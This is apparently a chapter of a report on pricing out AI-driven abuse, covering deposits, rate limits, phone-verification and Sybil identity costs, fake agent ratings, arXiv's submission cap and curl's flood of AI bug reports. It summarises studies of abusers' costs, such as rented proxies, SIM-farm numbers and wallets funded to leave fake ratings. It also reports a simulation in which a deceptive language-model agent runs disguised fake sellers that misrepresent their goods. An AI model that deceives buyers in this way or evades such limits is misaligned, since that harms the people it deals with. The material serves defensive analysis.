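Agents might be better suited to deposits than people are. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, argue that human dealings depend heavily on unwritten rules, which agents do not reliably follow, and that agents are less deterred than people by legal trouble or a bad reputation. Allen and colleagues therefore want markets to attach an explicit cost to bad behaviour, as cryptocurrencies do, at least where agents "are designed to be rational".

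The legal scholar Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents do not value money by default, so it is unclear how a financial penalty would deter them. A deposit can still deter the owner, who may change the agent's instructions or shut it down. It can also influence an agent that is instructed to make a profit and tracks its losses.

If neither the owner nor the agent cares about losing the deposit, it won't deter them, but forfeited deposits will still use up the agent's budget. With $5, an agent like those from iLands could send 250 emails at $0.02 each, but only about ten if it lost a $1 deposit on half of them. An owner with a large budget can keep paying.

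Deposits have a clear advantage over fines when an agent holds its own money and has no operator whom a court could reach, a case Allen and colleagues discuss. Nobody can collect a fine from such an agent, but a market can keep a deposit it already holds.

### Deposits on bug reports

Many software projects pay bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws. AI-written reports have made these programs much harder to manage. Cohen's *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits* proposes that people pay a deposit when they submit a report. A reader who had taken part in a security competition replied that its judges went through hundreds of reports and found only a few valid ones. Readers of *Death by a thousand slops*, a post by the maintainer of the widely used download tool curl, also suggested a small charge, refunded if the bug was real.

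Suppose the deposit is $50, the reward is $1,000, and reporters lose the deposit whenever the bug does not exist. Someone who submits whatever a model produces and is right one time in a hundred earns an average of $10 per report and loses $49.50. A careful researcher who is right one time in three earns an average of $333 and loses $33. The reward is large enough that the deposit makes reporting unprofitable for the first person but not for the researcher, who still loses it two times out of three. If the project paid no reward, the researcher would lose an average of $33 per report for helping it.

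The project could instead keep deposits only for reports that someone invented or never checked. That would be fairer to researchers, but it is harder to judge how a report was produced than whether a bug exists. A project that keeps forfeited deposits would also gain from rejecting a valid report, since it would keep the deposit and avoid paying the reward. One of Cohen's readers suggested giving forfeited deposits to charity, as Bonded Sender did.

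Nobody appears to have published measurements of such deposits' effects. The large bug bounty platforms have chosen other measures so far. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* describes stricter vetting and AI tools that filter submissions.

### Who pays for the judging

Unlike a stamp, a deposit requires someone to judge whether abuse occurred, and that person's time can cost more than the deposit. If a refund clerk earns $20 an hour and needs two minutes to decide whether a claim is abusive, each ruling costs 67 cents, more than the 60-cent deposit. A campaigner who files ten thousand false claims loses about $4,800 and takes up 333 hours of the clerks' time. The deposit makes false claims more expensive to file, but clerks still have to review them, and they can review only so many.

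SYLVA pays for its judging out of the forfeited deposit, which easily covers the cost of having three agents repeat a step. This works for steps that software can repeat cheaply, such as a currency conversion, but software can't repeat a delivery to find out whether a parcel arrived broken.

Judging only the cases that someone complains about saves a lot of work, but agents can write complaints too. Under Bonded Sender's rules, 50 complaints above the threshold would have used up a $1,000 bond. At $0.02 per complaint, a competitor's agent could write all 50 for $1. IronPort said it weighted complaints to remove false ones, so someone had to judge the complaints as well.

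Some designs make the judges post deposits. In *TRUST* (2026), a proposal for checking the work of AI systems, human auditors earn a reward if they vote with the majority and may lose money if they don't. Suppose the reward is $1, the penalty is $5, and an auditor who votes against the majority has a 50 percent chance of paying it. An auditor who votes against the majority 10 percent of the time earns an average of 65 cents per vote, while one who does so 30 percent of the time loses an average of 5 cents. This discourages careless voting, but it can also penalize an auditor who finds an error everyone else missed. When a case is difficult, the safest way to earn the reward is to guess how the other auditors will vote.

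## Rate limits and the price of an identity

A rate limit caps how many actions one address, account or person may take in a period. People who stay below the cap pay nothing, and the service only has to count actions, whereas a deposit requires someone to judge whether abuse took place. A rate limit works only if the service can tell when two requests come from the same party.

### The token bucket

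Many services limit requests with a token bucket. The service keeps a count of tokens for each address or account, adds r tokens per minute up to a maximum of B, and subtracts one for each request. (These tokens are unrelated to the tokens that language models process.) It refuses requests while the count is zero. One address can therefore make at most B + r·t requests in t minutes.

A rate limiter might use a bucket that holds 20 tokens and gains 10 a minute, where each page request uses one. Someone who opens 15 pages in quick succession notices no delay, and the bucket is full again 90 seconds later. A scraper requesting a million pages gets the first 20 at once and the rest at 10 a minute, which takes about 69 days.

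With n addresses, the maximum rises to n·(B + r·t). A scraper with 1,000 addresses needs to fetch only 1,000 pages through each, and finishes in 98 minutes. The scraper that hit Symbiote's website made only about two requests per address, so none of its buckets would have come close to running out. A limit of one request per address would have blocked every human visitor.

### What the limit is worth

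In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. John Douceur introduced the idea in 2002. His main result, as summarised in *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026), is that a distributed system without a central authority cannot in general prevent such attacks.

Computing puzzles don't reliably limit each person to one identity. If a network admits anyone who solves a puzzle within a minute, and the puzzle is easy enough for an old laptop, someone with a hundred times the laptop's computing power can join as a hundred participants. A harder puzzle would exclude the laptop before it stopped the attacker. If the network tests newcomers at different times, an attacker can create many identities with one ordinary computer by solving the puzzles one after another. A central authority could check passports instead, but then everyone would have to trust that authority.

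Most services can tolerate some fake identities if they are expensive enough. Let I be the price of an identity and A the number of actions it allows before it expires or the service blocks it. For someone who can buy more identities, a rate limit adds I/A to the cost of each action.

The refund scheme stops being profitable once each false claim costs an extra 48 cents. If an account costs $1 and the service blocks it after 50 false claims, the limit adds only 2 cents per claim. To add at least 48 cents, the service would have to block the account after two false claims. Better detection helps by lowering A, even if it never catches a first offence. An honest customer usually already has a phone number and an account, so a high I costs that person little.

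### Network addresses

Rate limits are easiest to apply by network address, because every request carries one, but many people can share an address. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) gives the example of a service that allows each visitor ten requests a second. If the service believes an address belongs to a VPN, which carries many people's traffic, it might allow that address 100. The higher limit avoids cutting people off for using the same VPN, but it also lets one abuser on the VPN use up most of the 100.

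Scrapers can also rent residential proxies, which send their traffic through ordinary households' internet connections. Providers usually charge by the gigabyte rather than by the address. Suppose a gigabyte costs $3 and a web page takes 100 kilobytes. A million pages then cost $300, whether they go through a thousand addresses or half a million. Under this kind of pricing, a tighter limit per address doesn't increase the scraper's proxy bill.

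The $300 is still hundreds of times the 36 cents that a scraper with its own browser would spend on computing to solve a million Anubis puzzles. Cheaper inference does not reduce the $300, because that money pays for access to somebody's internet connection. Someone who has hacked the computers they use pays neither amount.

### Phone numbers

An account that requires only an email address and a CAPTCHA costs an agent very little, and the cost falls as inference gets cheaper. Many services therefore also text a code to a phone number. Vendors with racks of SIM cards now receive these codes and sell them.

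The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) tracks what these vendors charge. Its developers found seventeen vendors and looked more closely at the ten with the most web traffic. To be included, a vendor must publish both its prices and its stock, preferably without requiring a login. A program collects the figures daily for more than 500 online platforms. COTSI's *Methodology* says the averages give more weight to offers with more stock. The approach comes from *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*.

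The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports average prices for the year to July 2025. The table applies them to the refund scheme, which needs an added cost of 48 cents per claim:

| Country of the phone number | Price of one verification | Added cost per claim, 50 claims per account | Added cost per claim, 5 claims per account |
|---|---|---|---|
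| Japan | $4.93 | 9.9 cents | 98.6 cents |
| Australia | $3.24 | 6.5 cents | 64.8 cents |
| United States | $0.26 | 0.5 cents | 5.2 cents |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | 0.2 cents | 2.0 cents |
| Russia | $0.08 | 0.2 cents | 1.6 cents |

An honest customer in the example makes five claims a year, so the service can't set the limit much lower. At that limit, Japanese and Australian numbers would be expensive enough to stop the scheme, but American ones would have to cost about nine times what they do now. If honest customers' agents start making fifty claims a year and the service raises the limit to match, even Japanese numbers would have to cost five times what they do now.

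These differences come from the cost of SIM cards and from rules that require photo identification to buy one, neither of which has anything to do with inference. However, if a service accepts foreign numbers, an abuser can use numbers from the cheapest country it accepts. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, points out that a Facebook account registered in Russia can post about American elections without most readers noticing. Foreign accounts are easier to spot on WhatsApp and Telegram, which show users' numbers. Verifications for them cost $1.02 and $0.89 on average, compared with $0.08 for Meta. In the 30 days before national elections, prices rose by 15 percent for WhatsApp and 12 percent for Telegram, but the researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram.

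A working account can cost more than the listed price because some phone numbers fail verification. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21 percent of the time and another's more than 90 percent. If the first vendor keeps the money for failed attempts, a successful one costs nearly five times the listed price. Much of the difference came from virtual numbers, which platforms have learned to recognise. Platforms find it harder to distinguish a vendor's physical SIM cards from an ordinary customer's.

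Governments can push prices up too. The United Kingdom passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025. Russia banned registering accounts for third parties, and by September vendors had stopped offering Russian numbers, though sellers in Russia still offered numbers from other countries.

### One number for several accounts

Anton Dek, the study's other leader, notes that one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms. Vendors recover the card's cost on popular services and then profit from the rest. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues call this identity amortization. The holder spreads the cost of an identity over several services, so the cost per service is lower than its operator assumes.

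In their basic model, a resource such as a SIM card costs K and supports up to m accounts, and each account also costs c by itself. Someone who wants g accounts pays K for every group of m, rounded up, plus g·c. Suppose a SIM costs $5 and a service accepts five accounts per number. Opening an account takes $2 of a person's time, or $0.02 with an agent:

| | Opened by hand | Opened by an agent |
|---|---|---|
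| Cost per account with a SIM for each | $7.00 | $5.02 |
| Cost per account with five accounts on a SIM | $3.00 | $1.02 |

A service that assumes one SIM per account would estimate that agents had cut the cost of a fake account by 28 percent, when it has actually fallen by 66 percent. Agents remove most of the cost that the abuser couldn't spread across several accounts, although the price of the SIM stays the same.

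Using published phone-verification prices, Maleki and colleagues calculate that services overestimate an attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3 if they assume that each account uses a separate phone number. Attackers often share a number among accounts. An earlier study of Google accounts, which they cite, found that 58 percent of the abusive accounts used phone numbers linked to five or more accounts.

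The Tor network, which relays traffic through servers run by volunteers, had a similar problem with addresses. In 2023 it raised the number of servers allowed per address from two to eight. In Maleki and colleagues' model, this reduced the cost of an attack on Tor's directory of hidden websites by between 8 and 72 percent, depending on how expensive an address is compared with a server.

They favour limiting how many accounts can share a phone number. If the service accepts only one account per number, the agent's cost in the table goes back to $5.02, and a person with one account pays no more than before. Charging more for numbers would also hurt honest users, sometimes more than it hurts the attacker. A strict limit does burden families who share a phone, though.

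### Devices and people

A service can also attach the limit to a device, using the attestation that United Nations University recommends as a defence against automated CAPTCHA solving. There seems to be no index of what abusers pay for devices. If a used phone costs $50, the refund desk has to block it within about a hundred false claims to add 48 cents to the cost of each. To do so, the desk has to recognise the phone when it is used again. Attestation that proves a phone is genuine without identifying it cannot show that a hundred accounts share one phone.

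The scarcest kind of identity is one tied to a verified person. An abuser who needs a thousand of them must recruit a thousand people, steal a thousand people's documents, or persuade an official to register people who don't exist. These identities also have no established price.

| What the service counts | Price of one more | Effect of cheaper inference |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | No standard price, since providers usually charge by the gigabyte | Almost none |
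| Account with an email address | A solved CAPTCHA and a filled-in form, often less than a cent | Lowers most of the price |
| Account with a phone number | From $0.08 for Russia to $4.93 for Japan, plus the form | Lowers the cost of the form |
| Device | A cheap phone, spread over everything it does | Almost none |
| Verified person | Whatever someone charges to lend an identity | Little, unless agents can pass the check |

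The last row depends on how the service verifies people. An online check that compares a passport photo with a video of a face is partly a CAPTCHA, and a model that produces convincing pictures can weaken it. Appearing in person at an office is much harder to automate.

### Ratings at a quarter of a cent

Identities are nearly free in blockchain markets for AI agents, because an agent acts through a wallet and anyone can create as many wallets as they like. ERC-8004, live on Ethereum since January 2026, is a standard for registering agents and recording ratings of them, so that an agent can look up a stranger before paying it. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to mid-May and found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings.

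The only rule against fakes that the rating software enforces is that owners may not rate their own agents. An owner can get around it by putting a little money into a new wallet and rating the agent from there. To look for this, Xiong and colleagues traced who first sent money to each reviewer's wallet and flagged reviewers who shared a funder.

| | Median fee for one rating | Ratings from flagged reviewers | Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those |
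|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | $0.055 | 41.4% | 15.8% |
| Binance Smart Chain | $0.0042 | 96.3% | 77.9% |
| Base | $0.0027 | 92.6% | 86.8% |

At the median fee, all 113,677 flagged ratings on Base would have cost about $307. The share of flagged ratings is much lower on Ethereum, where a rating costs 13 to 20 times as much. That fits the idea that price matters, but three blockchains with different users are too few to prove it.

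A shared source of money does not prove fraud, since a company that gives its customers starting funds would leave the same trace. But some patterns are hard to explain innocently. One operator on Base funded 80 wallets, each of which gave ten agents a perfect score of 100, and 79 of them made no further transactions.

ERC-8004 lets reviewers attach proof that they paid the agent they are rating. On Base, reviewers claimed to have this proof for 770 ratings, and 92.6 percent of those ratings came from flagged reviewers, the same share as for ratings with no evidence. The registry never checks the claim, so a reviewer can enter anything. If the registry verified payments, a fake rating would cost whatever the agent charges instead of a quarter of a cent, unless the agent's owner is the one paying, since the money would come back to him.

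The ratings are also easy to distort because the registry averages them and sets almost no limit on how high or low a rating can be. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about minus 155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. If the registry used the median, an attacker would have to supply about half the ratings to do the same.

Among agents on Base with payments that Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median agent had received 70 cents. That is a small sum to steal, but it is 259 times the cost of a fake rating. A fake rating with even a 1 percent chance of winning one more customer who pays 70 cents would return more than twice its cost.

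### Starting again with a clean name

A fraudster who can open new accounts also escapes a bad reputation. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) simulated a used-car market with twelve sellers and twelve buyers, all language models. One deceptive agent controlled some of the sellers and advertised poor cars as good ones, using a different writing style for each seller. Buyers rated sellers after a purchase, and a seller's reputation was the share of its last ten votes that were positive. When a fake seller's reputation fell below 0.3, the agent replaced that seller with a new one, whose reputation started at 0.8.

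When the deceptive agent controlled three of the twelve sellers, it took less than 5 percent of all revenue. When it controlled nine, it took between 10 and 17 percent, depending on which model the buyers used. That is well below its 75 percent share of the sellers, so buyers were fairly careful. But they also bought less. Bids per round fell from about ten to six, so honest sellers may well have lost customers.

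Karten and colleagues then told the buyers to compare each price with the claimed quality and check whether the seller's reputation matched the description. When half the sellers were fake, this cut the fraudulent share of revenue by around 30 percent. They ran each setting only three times, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

In this market, every new name starts with a free reputation of 0.8. If the market started sellers at 0.3 instead, a fraudster would have to earn buyers' trust before cheating them. But honest newcomers would also have to earn that trust, perhaps by selling their first cars at a loss. That loss would be the price of an identity, which an honest newcomer would pay once and a fraudster would pay again for every new name.

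### Limiting the loss instead of finding the fakes

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a design that does not require deciding which agents are real. Agents extend trust to one another in fixed amounts of money. An agent can pay a stranger only if a chain of trust connects them and every link has enough unused capacity.

Suppose two honest agents each extend $10 of trust to accounts that a fraudster controls. Even if the fraudster creates 10,000 more accounts that trust one another with $1,000 each, every payment from an honest agent still has to cross one of the two original links, so at most $20 is at risk at any time. The system reserves the trust a payment uses while the payment is open, releases it after a good or neutral review, and permanently removes it after a bad one.

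A fraudster could also pose as a customer and use bad reviews to destroy trust between honest agents. The fraudster must first pay honest agents, because only their satisfied customers gain the trust needed for a route through them. Chains also have a maximum length, and if that is four links, each dollar paid to honest agents can destroy at most three dollars of trust between them.

Zhang and colleagues tested the design with up to 10,000 fake identities, and losses stayed within the limit. But a set of agents whom everyone assumes to be honest must grant the first trust, so the system again depends on a kind of authority. A newcomer who wants to sell has to pay one of these agents to join. Authorising a typical payment also costs between 4 and 21 cents, which is acceptable for a $20 job but can exceed the value of the very small payments agents often make.

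### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth lets websites count the requests from a company's agents without relying on network addresses. The company publishes a public key under its own domain name, and its agents sign each request with the matching private key. The website looks up the public key, uses it to check the signature and can then apply one limit to the whole company, however many addresses it uses.

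Cloudflare reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Google, Amazon's cloud division and Cloudflare itself sign requests from their platforms. Signing identifies the operator, which makes it less likely to be blocked by mistake. A scraper that expects to be blocked has no reason to identify itself. It can leave its requests unsigned and imitate a browser, or register a new domain name. The phishing domains in Nosyk and colleagues' study cost $4.71 on average. At that price, the refund desk would have to block a new domain within nine claims.

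Signatures also let websites favour one company's agents over another's and record what each operator reads. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose a version that hides the operator's identity:

1. An agent's operator registers with an organisation called an anchor. The anchor may check that the operator is a registered company or owns a domain, or it may charge $100.
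2. The anchor gives the agent a signed endorsement.
3. When the agent visits a new website, it proves that it holds a valid endorsement without showing it. The technique, a zero-knowledge proof, reveals nothing else about the holder.
4. The proof includes a number calculated from the endorsement, the website's name and the current time window. The same agent always produces the same number for the same website and window, so it cannot register twice. Two websites that compare their numbers cannot tell that they belong to one agent.
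5. The website, or a partner, issues a credential that is good for a certain number of requests. The agent uses it up bit by bit, and the website cannot link one request to another.

A personhood credential can work in much the same way. Its issuer checks that each applicant is a human who has not applied before. The number in step 4 then limits each person to one account per website, without revealing the person's identity to any website.

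Anonymity changes the value of A because a website that cannot recognise an abusive agent cannot block it individually, and the agent gets a new allowance in each time window. Suppose an endorsement costs $100, lasts a year and allows five refund claims a day. Spread over 1,825 claims, it adds 5.5 cents to the cost of each. To raise that to 48 cents, the website would have to allow no more than 17 claims a month. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that their system does not support lists of blocked agents, and that a bot can obtain several credentials where registration is cheap and lax.

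According to Cloudflare, a system can be decentralised, anonymous or accountable, but only two of the three at once. Its engineers are working on tokens that would let someone prove they have a good record with a service without revealing who they are.

### Lending, gatekeepers and exclusion

People may rent out their personhood credentials. If one rents for $5 a year and the refund desk allows five claims per person, the rent adds $1 to each claim, which is enough to stop the scheme. But if the renter uses the credential at twenty services, each service's share of the rent is only 25 cents, and the added cost at the refund desk falls to 5 cents per claim. This is another case of identity amortization, which a credential that works everywhere encourages.

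Issuers can tie a credential to a phone or ask for a fingerprint at each use. This makes lending harder, although a willing lender can still approve each request. It also hinders people who want their own agent to act for them. If people can give a credential to their own agent, they can probably also give it to someone else's.

The issuer decides whom to admit, and a dishonest one could issue credentials to a million people who don't exist. Rescorla and Barnes would like agents to need only a few credentials, which is easiest with few anchors, but each anchor then matters more. They also warn that a website acting as its own anchor could give every user a different key, which would undo the anonymity. Cloudflare proposes judging any such system by whether people anywhere can build their own device and browser and still use the web. Cloudflare sells protection against bots, so it would probably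 have a role in whatever system emerges, but the test is sensible and would count against its own products too.

Requirements also exclude people by accident. Cloudflare mentions owners of older devices that cannot provide attestation, and people without an Apple or Google account. A rule that only verified humans may post would exclude anyone who lacks the documents needed for verification.

Deployment in late 2026 is uneven. Large operators sign their agents' requests. Privacy Pass, an older kind of anonymous token that can show its holder has solved a challenge, handles billions of tokens a day on Cloudflare's network, mostly for privacy relay services. It cannot adjust a limit after issuing tokens, so if a visitor receives 100 and starts to misbehave, the remaining ones stay valid. Rescorla and Barnes state that their July draft has not yet had significant security analysis. As of April,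 Cloudflare knew of no widely deployed system that made a party both anonymous and accountable.

### Two papers a month

arXiv, the free archive where researchers post papers before peer review, introduced a fixed limit for all submitters on 1 October 2026. Each submitter may now send in two new papers per calendar month and have three under consideration at once. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that before AI there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and volunteer moderators only had to restrain the few people far above it. In September, arXiv received 40,363 submissions, about twice as many as two years earlier, and staff and moderators had almost 9,000 support tickets to handle. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools.

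Submissions rose 4.4 percent in October to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Doubling in two years means growing about 2.9 percent a month, so October's increase was slightly above the trend.

The cap evidently did not reduce the total in its first month, but it may still have had an effect. If a hundred people had each been submitting ten papers a month, holding them to two would remove 800 papers, or 2 percent of September's total, and a single month of ordinary growth would hide that. The total also does not measure quality. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a relatively small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. If those authors now submit fewer,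 moderators could be better off even in a record month.

The limit may also be easy to avoid. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) noted that it applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large collaborations can take turns. Six colleagues who already have accounts can submit twelve joint papers a month without paying for new identities.

New arXiv accounts are harder to get than accounts on most websites. Since January, first-time authors have needed an endorsement from an established author. Before that, an academic email address was enough. In May, arXiv also announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-written work. Endorsements are not openly sold for 26 cents, and someone who loses an account has to find another colleague willing to vouch for them. Figures on new accounts and on submissions per person before and after the cap would show whether people are submitting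 less or spreading the same papers over more names.

Some productive researchers will reach the limit through legitimate work. Avasthi (2026), in a post drafted with the help of an AI model, objects that the cap ties the pace of published science to how much time volunteers have. People who use AI to run analyses overnight can now get from a question to a result in days, and even rejected papers count towards their limit of two, so the cap already constrains them.

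## When checking costs more than producing: the limits of human review

arXiv's cap protects moderators, whose time does not get cheaper when models do. Developers who review reports of security flaws have the same problem. In an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, quoted an example from the security company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take $128,000 worth of engineers' time.

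Each finding therefore cost about 9 cents to produce and would cost $36 to check, or 400 times as much. The half hour is an assumption by Contrast Security, which sells security software. But even if three minutes were enough, checking would still cost 40 times as much as producing.

### When the load outgrows the reviewers

Let V be the number of submissions in a period, L the reviewer time each one needs, and C the reviewer time available. According to Naito, reviewers can examine everything properly only if

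V × L ≤ C

The review load is V × L. Five reviewers who each work 40 hours a week can spend two hours on each of 100 submissions. If 200 arrive, they must ignore half or spend one hour on each. Naito cites research on patent examiners who had less time per application after a promotion. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

Naito then assumes that the load grows by a fixed percentage each year, while hiring and training add a fixed amount of capacity. Suppose an office uses half its capacity today, its load grows 30 percent a year, and it adds a tenth of its original staff every year:

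| Year | Review load | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 65 | 110 |
| 2 | 85 | 120 |
| 3 | 110 | 130 |
| 4 | 143 | 140 |
| 5 | 186 | 150 |

The load overtakes capacity just before the end of the fourth year. In general, if s is the initial ratio of capacity to load, g the growth rate of the load and a the yearly addition to capacity, this happens at the time t when

(1 + g)^t = s·(1 + a·t)

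For any positive g, the left side eventually exceeds the right. A one-time doubling of staff doubles s, which delays the overload by ln 2 / ln 1.3, or 2.6 years, if capacity is otherwise constant. Permanently removing 95 percent of the load delays it by 11.4 years. Halving the growth rate to 15 percent nearly doubles the time left. An office could avoid the overload only if its capacity also grew by 30 percent every year.

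The 30 percent growth rate is an example, and no load grows at a constant rate forever. Naito's best evidence on volume is that researchers who adopted language models wrote 24 to 89 percent more preprints, depending on their field and background. Each researcher's output makes this jump only once, so annual growth also depends on how quickly others adopt the models.

### Why a limit on submissions makes them longer

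Limiting how many submissions each person may make restrains V but not L. Applicants still want to get the most from each submission, and a patent application with more claims or a paper with more results is usually worth more. Someone writing without a model stops adding material when the effort outweighs the benefit. With a model, adding another fifty pages takes almost no effort, so submissions get longer even if nobody is trying to evade the limit. If an office accepts 1,000 applications a year and each takes 20 percent longer to review than the year before, its review load doubles in just under four years.

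Naito has no direct measurements of how fast L grows, but expects it to grow more slowly where the work happens outside a computer, as in clinical trials. Some evidence comes from patents, whose descriptions grew longer while patent offices charged for claims but not for length.

### A score, a cap on hours and a waiting room

Under Naito's proposal, the office first estimates how much work a submission will cause, without judging its content. It counts features such as pages, claims and cited references, and divides each count by the median for past submissions in the field. It raises any ratio below 1 to 1, then multiplies the ratios to get a score. An application with twice the usual pages, claims and references scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. One with ten times the usual pages but only a fifth of the usual claims and references scores 10. Without the minimum of 1 for each ratio, it would score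 0.4, less than the 1 that a typical application scores.

Offices would adjust the weight of each feature to match their own records of review time. Nobody has yet tested whether such a score predicts how long review takes.

The next step is to cap reviewers' hours, for example at 100 a week. If the score underestimates how long a submission will take to review, reviewers finish fewer submissions that week and carry the rest over.

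Anyone who exceeds the score limit or their personal allowance has to show identification at an office, wait there, and show it again to receive a passcode that admits one submission to the queue. The waiting time is a base time T multiplied by k, the ratio of the submission's score to the limit. If T is two hours and k is 8, the person waits sixteen hours, which they may split into several sessions.

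A submitter goes ahead if

π > c₀ + w·T·k + κ

where π is the expected payoff, c₀ the cost of preparing the submission, w the hourly cost of whoever waits, and κ the trouble of arranging it. At $30 an hour, a two-hour wait costs $60 and would stop speculative filings worth $50 each. The same formula gives the base wait of more than 166 hours mentioned earlier for a payoff of $10,000, with k = 2 and the other costs close to zero.

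To estimate how long the design might delay overload, Naito ran 100,000 simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. In the median run, the load first exceeded capacity in year 5 with hiring and training alone, and in year 8 with the full design. The median delay was three years.

That gain depends heavily on two guesses. Naito assumes that the score at first removes between 50 and 95 percent of the load, and that this effect fades over 5 to 50 years as applicants learn to write around the score. If the effect fades within about six years, the design does no better than hiring in most runs. Naito thinks applicants might need only a year or two to learn. The limit on submissions per person and the cap on hours are more reliable, but they don't remove the need to turn work away. By year 20, more than 90 percent of demand exceeded capacity in the median run under every strategy.

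### curl's bounty and what followed

The most detailed public record of such an overload comes from curl. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, Stenberg (2025) described a manageable routine in which a team of seven assessed the three or four security reports that arrived each week. Each assessment took between a few hours and several days and usually involved several people.

AI-written reports were already a nuisance. In May 2025, Stenberg announced that reporters would have to state whether they had used AI, and that the team would ban anyone who sent "AI slop" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The team had not yet received a valid report made with AI help. According to the Linux news site LWN, the question worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting that they had used AI. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day, though public shaming helped somewhat.

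ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* reported that the curl team received seven reports within sixteen hours in January 2026. curl stopped paying bounties at the end of that month. But by then Stenberg already knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

Reports came in faster after the bounty ended, although the deterrence condition suggests that lowering the value of a successful report should have reduced them. In May, Stenberg wrote that they were arriving twice as fast as in 2025 and that their quality was "way higher than ever before" (quoted in Willison, 2026). On one Thursday that month, 18 came in, as many as in two months two years earlier, according to Stenberg's weekly email, *Daniel's week* (18 May 2026). Some reporters presumably wanted credit or practice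 more than money, and finding a flaw took far less effort than before. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, notes that building a reproducer, a small program that triggers the flaw, used to be one of the hardest parts of the job and now takes "a prompt or two".

By the time of that October post, curl had received almost no invented reports since spring. AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of reports from the preceding months, and most were accurate, though far too long. Better models are one explanation, and the end of the bounty may be another, since people hoping for quick money had less reason to try. Google and Apple, which offer rewards, were still complaining about unvalidated or invalid AI reports in the second half of 2026. That fits the second explanation but doesn't prove it, because their products and reporters differ from curl's.

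Accurate reports are harder on reviewers. A made-up function name takes minutes to look up, whereas a plausible flaw takes hours or days to assess and then needs a fix and a public notice. V and L therefore rose together. The table assumes eight hours of work per report, a round figure:

| | Reports | Review load per week |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | About 2 a week | 17 hours |
| September 2025 | 3 to 4 a week | 28 hours |
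| May 2026 | More than 1 a day | More than 56 hours |
| One week in October 2026 | About 10 a day | 560 hours |

Seven people working full time on nothing else would have 280 hours a week. The October figure comes from an unusually bad week, but it shows how little spare time a small team has.

### Closing the door, then opening it wider

In June, *curl summer of bliss* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that curl would accept no vulnerability reports during July. The maintainers rested and returned to features they had neglected. *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) reported that no emergency had occurred and called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Stenberg added that nobody could yet know whether attackers had benefited. The pause can't have deterred much, since reporters only had to wait until August.

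A permanent closure would have been harmful. *Daniel's week* of 12 June 2026 reported 18 confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting publication. *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* reports that the October release fixed 22 more, one of them serious enough for the team to bring the release forward by several weeks. A barrier that kept reporters away could have left that flaw in curl, which runs in billions of installations.

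The team also cannot ignore minor flaws. Software projects publish vulnerabilities in a shared catalogue called CVE, and if curl refuses to list a real one, the reporter can appeal and someone else will list it. Since 26 October, curl has instead asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026) says in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that more than 90 percent of recent reports fell below high severity. The change spreads the work over more people but does not reduce the work per report. It also gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws.

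Pull requests, which are proposed code changes, caused a similar problem. *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026 describes a steep rise in AI-assisted pull requests over the previous month or so. Stenberg suspected that some contributors did not understand what their agents had written. curl now limits each contributor to two open pull requests, whether or not they use AI.

Unlike arXiv's monthly cap, this limit adjusts to how fast the reviewers work. A contributor whose two changes clear review in a day can send two more the next day, while one whose changes need weeks of correction has to wait. The number of changes awaiting review can never exceed twice the number of contributors. Someone with many accounts could still get around the limit, and it doesn't restrict the size of each change.

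### What other programmes changed

HackerOne runs bug bounties for many companies and hosts curl's private reports. Its *Navigating the AI Wave* dates the surge to February 2026. Between April and June, the company let programmes require a good track record from reporters and began sending reviewers the most critical reports first. From July, it required anyone submitting to a paid programme to verify their identity, which makes it harder for banned reporters to return. It also hired more reviewers and let AI agents close some reports automatically.

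Other organisations restricted who could report, or how much:

- GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private programme in July, as Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, described.
- In August, Apple capped the number of reports a person may have open. Ticong (2026), in *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*, noted concerns that this would delay credible disclosures.
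- Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source programme after invalid AI submissions overwhelmed its reviewers, according to Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*.

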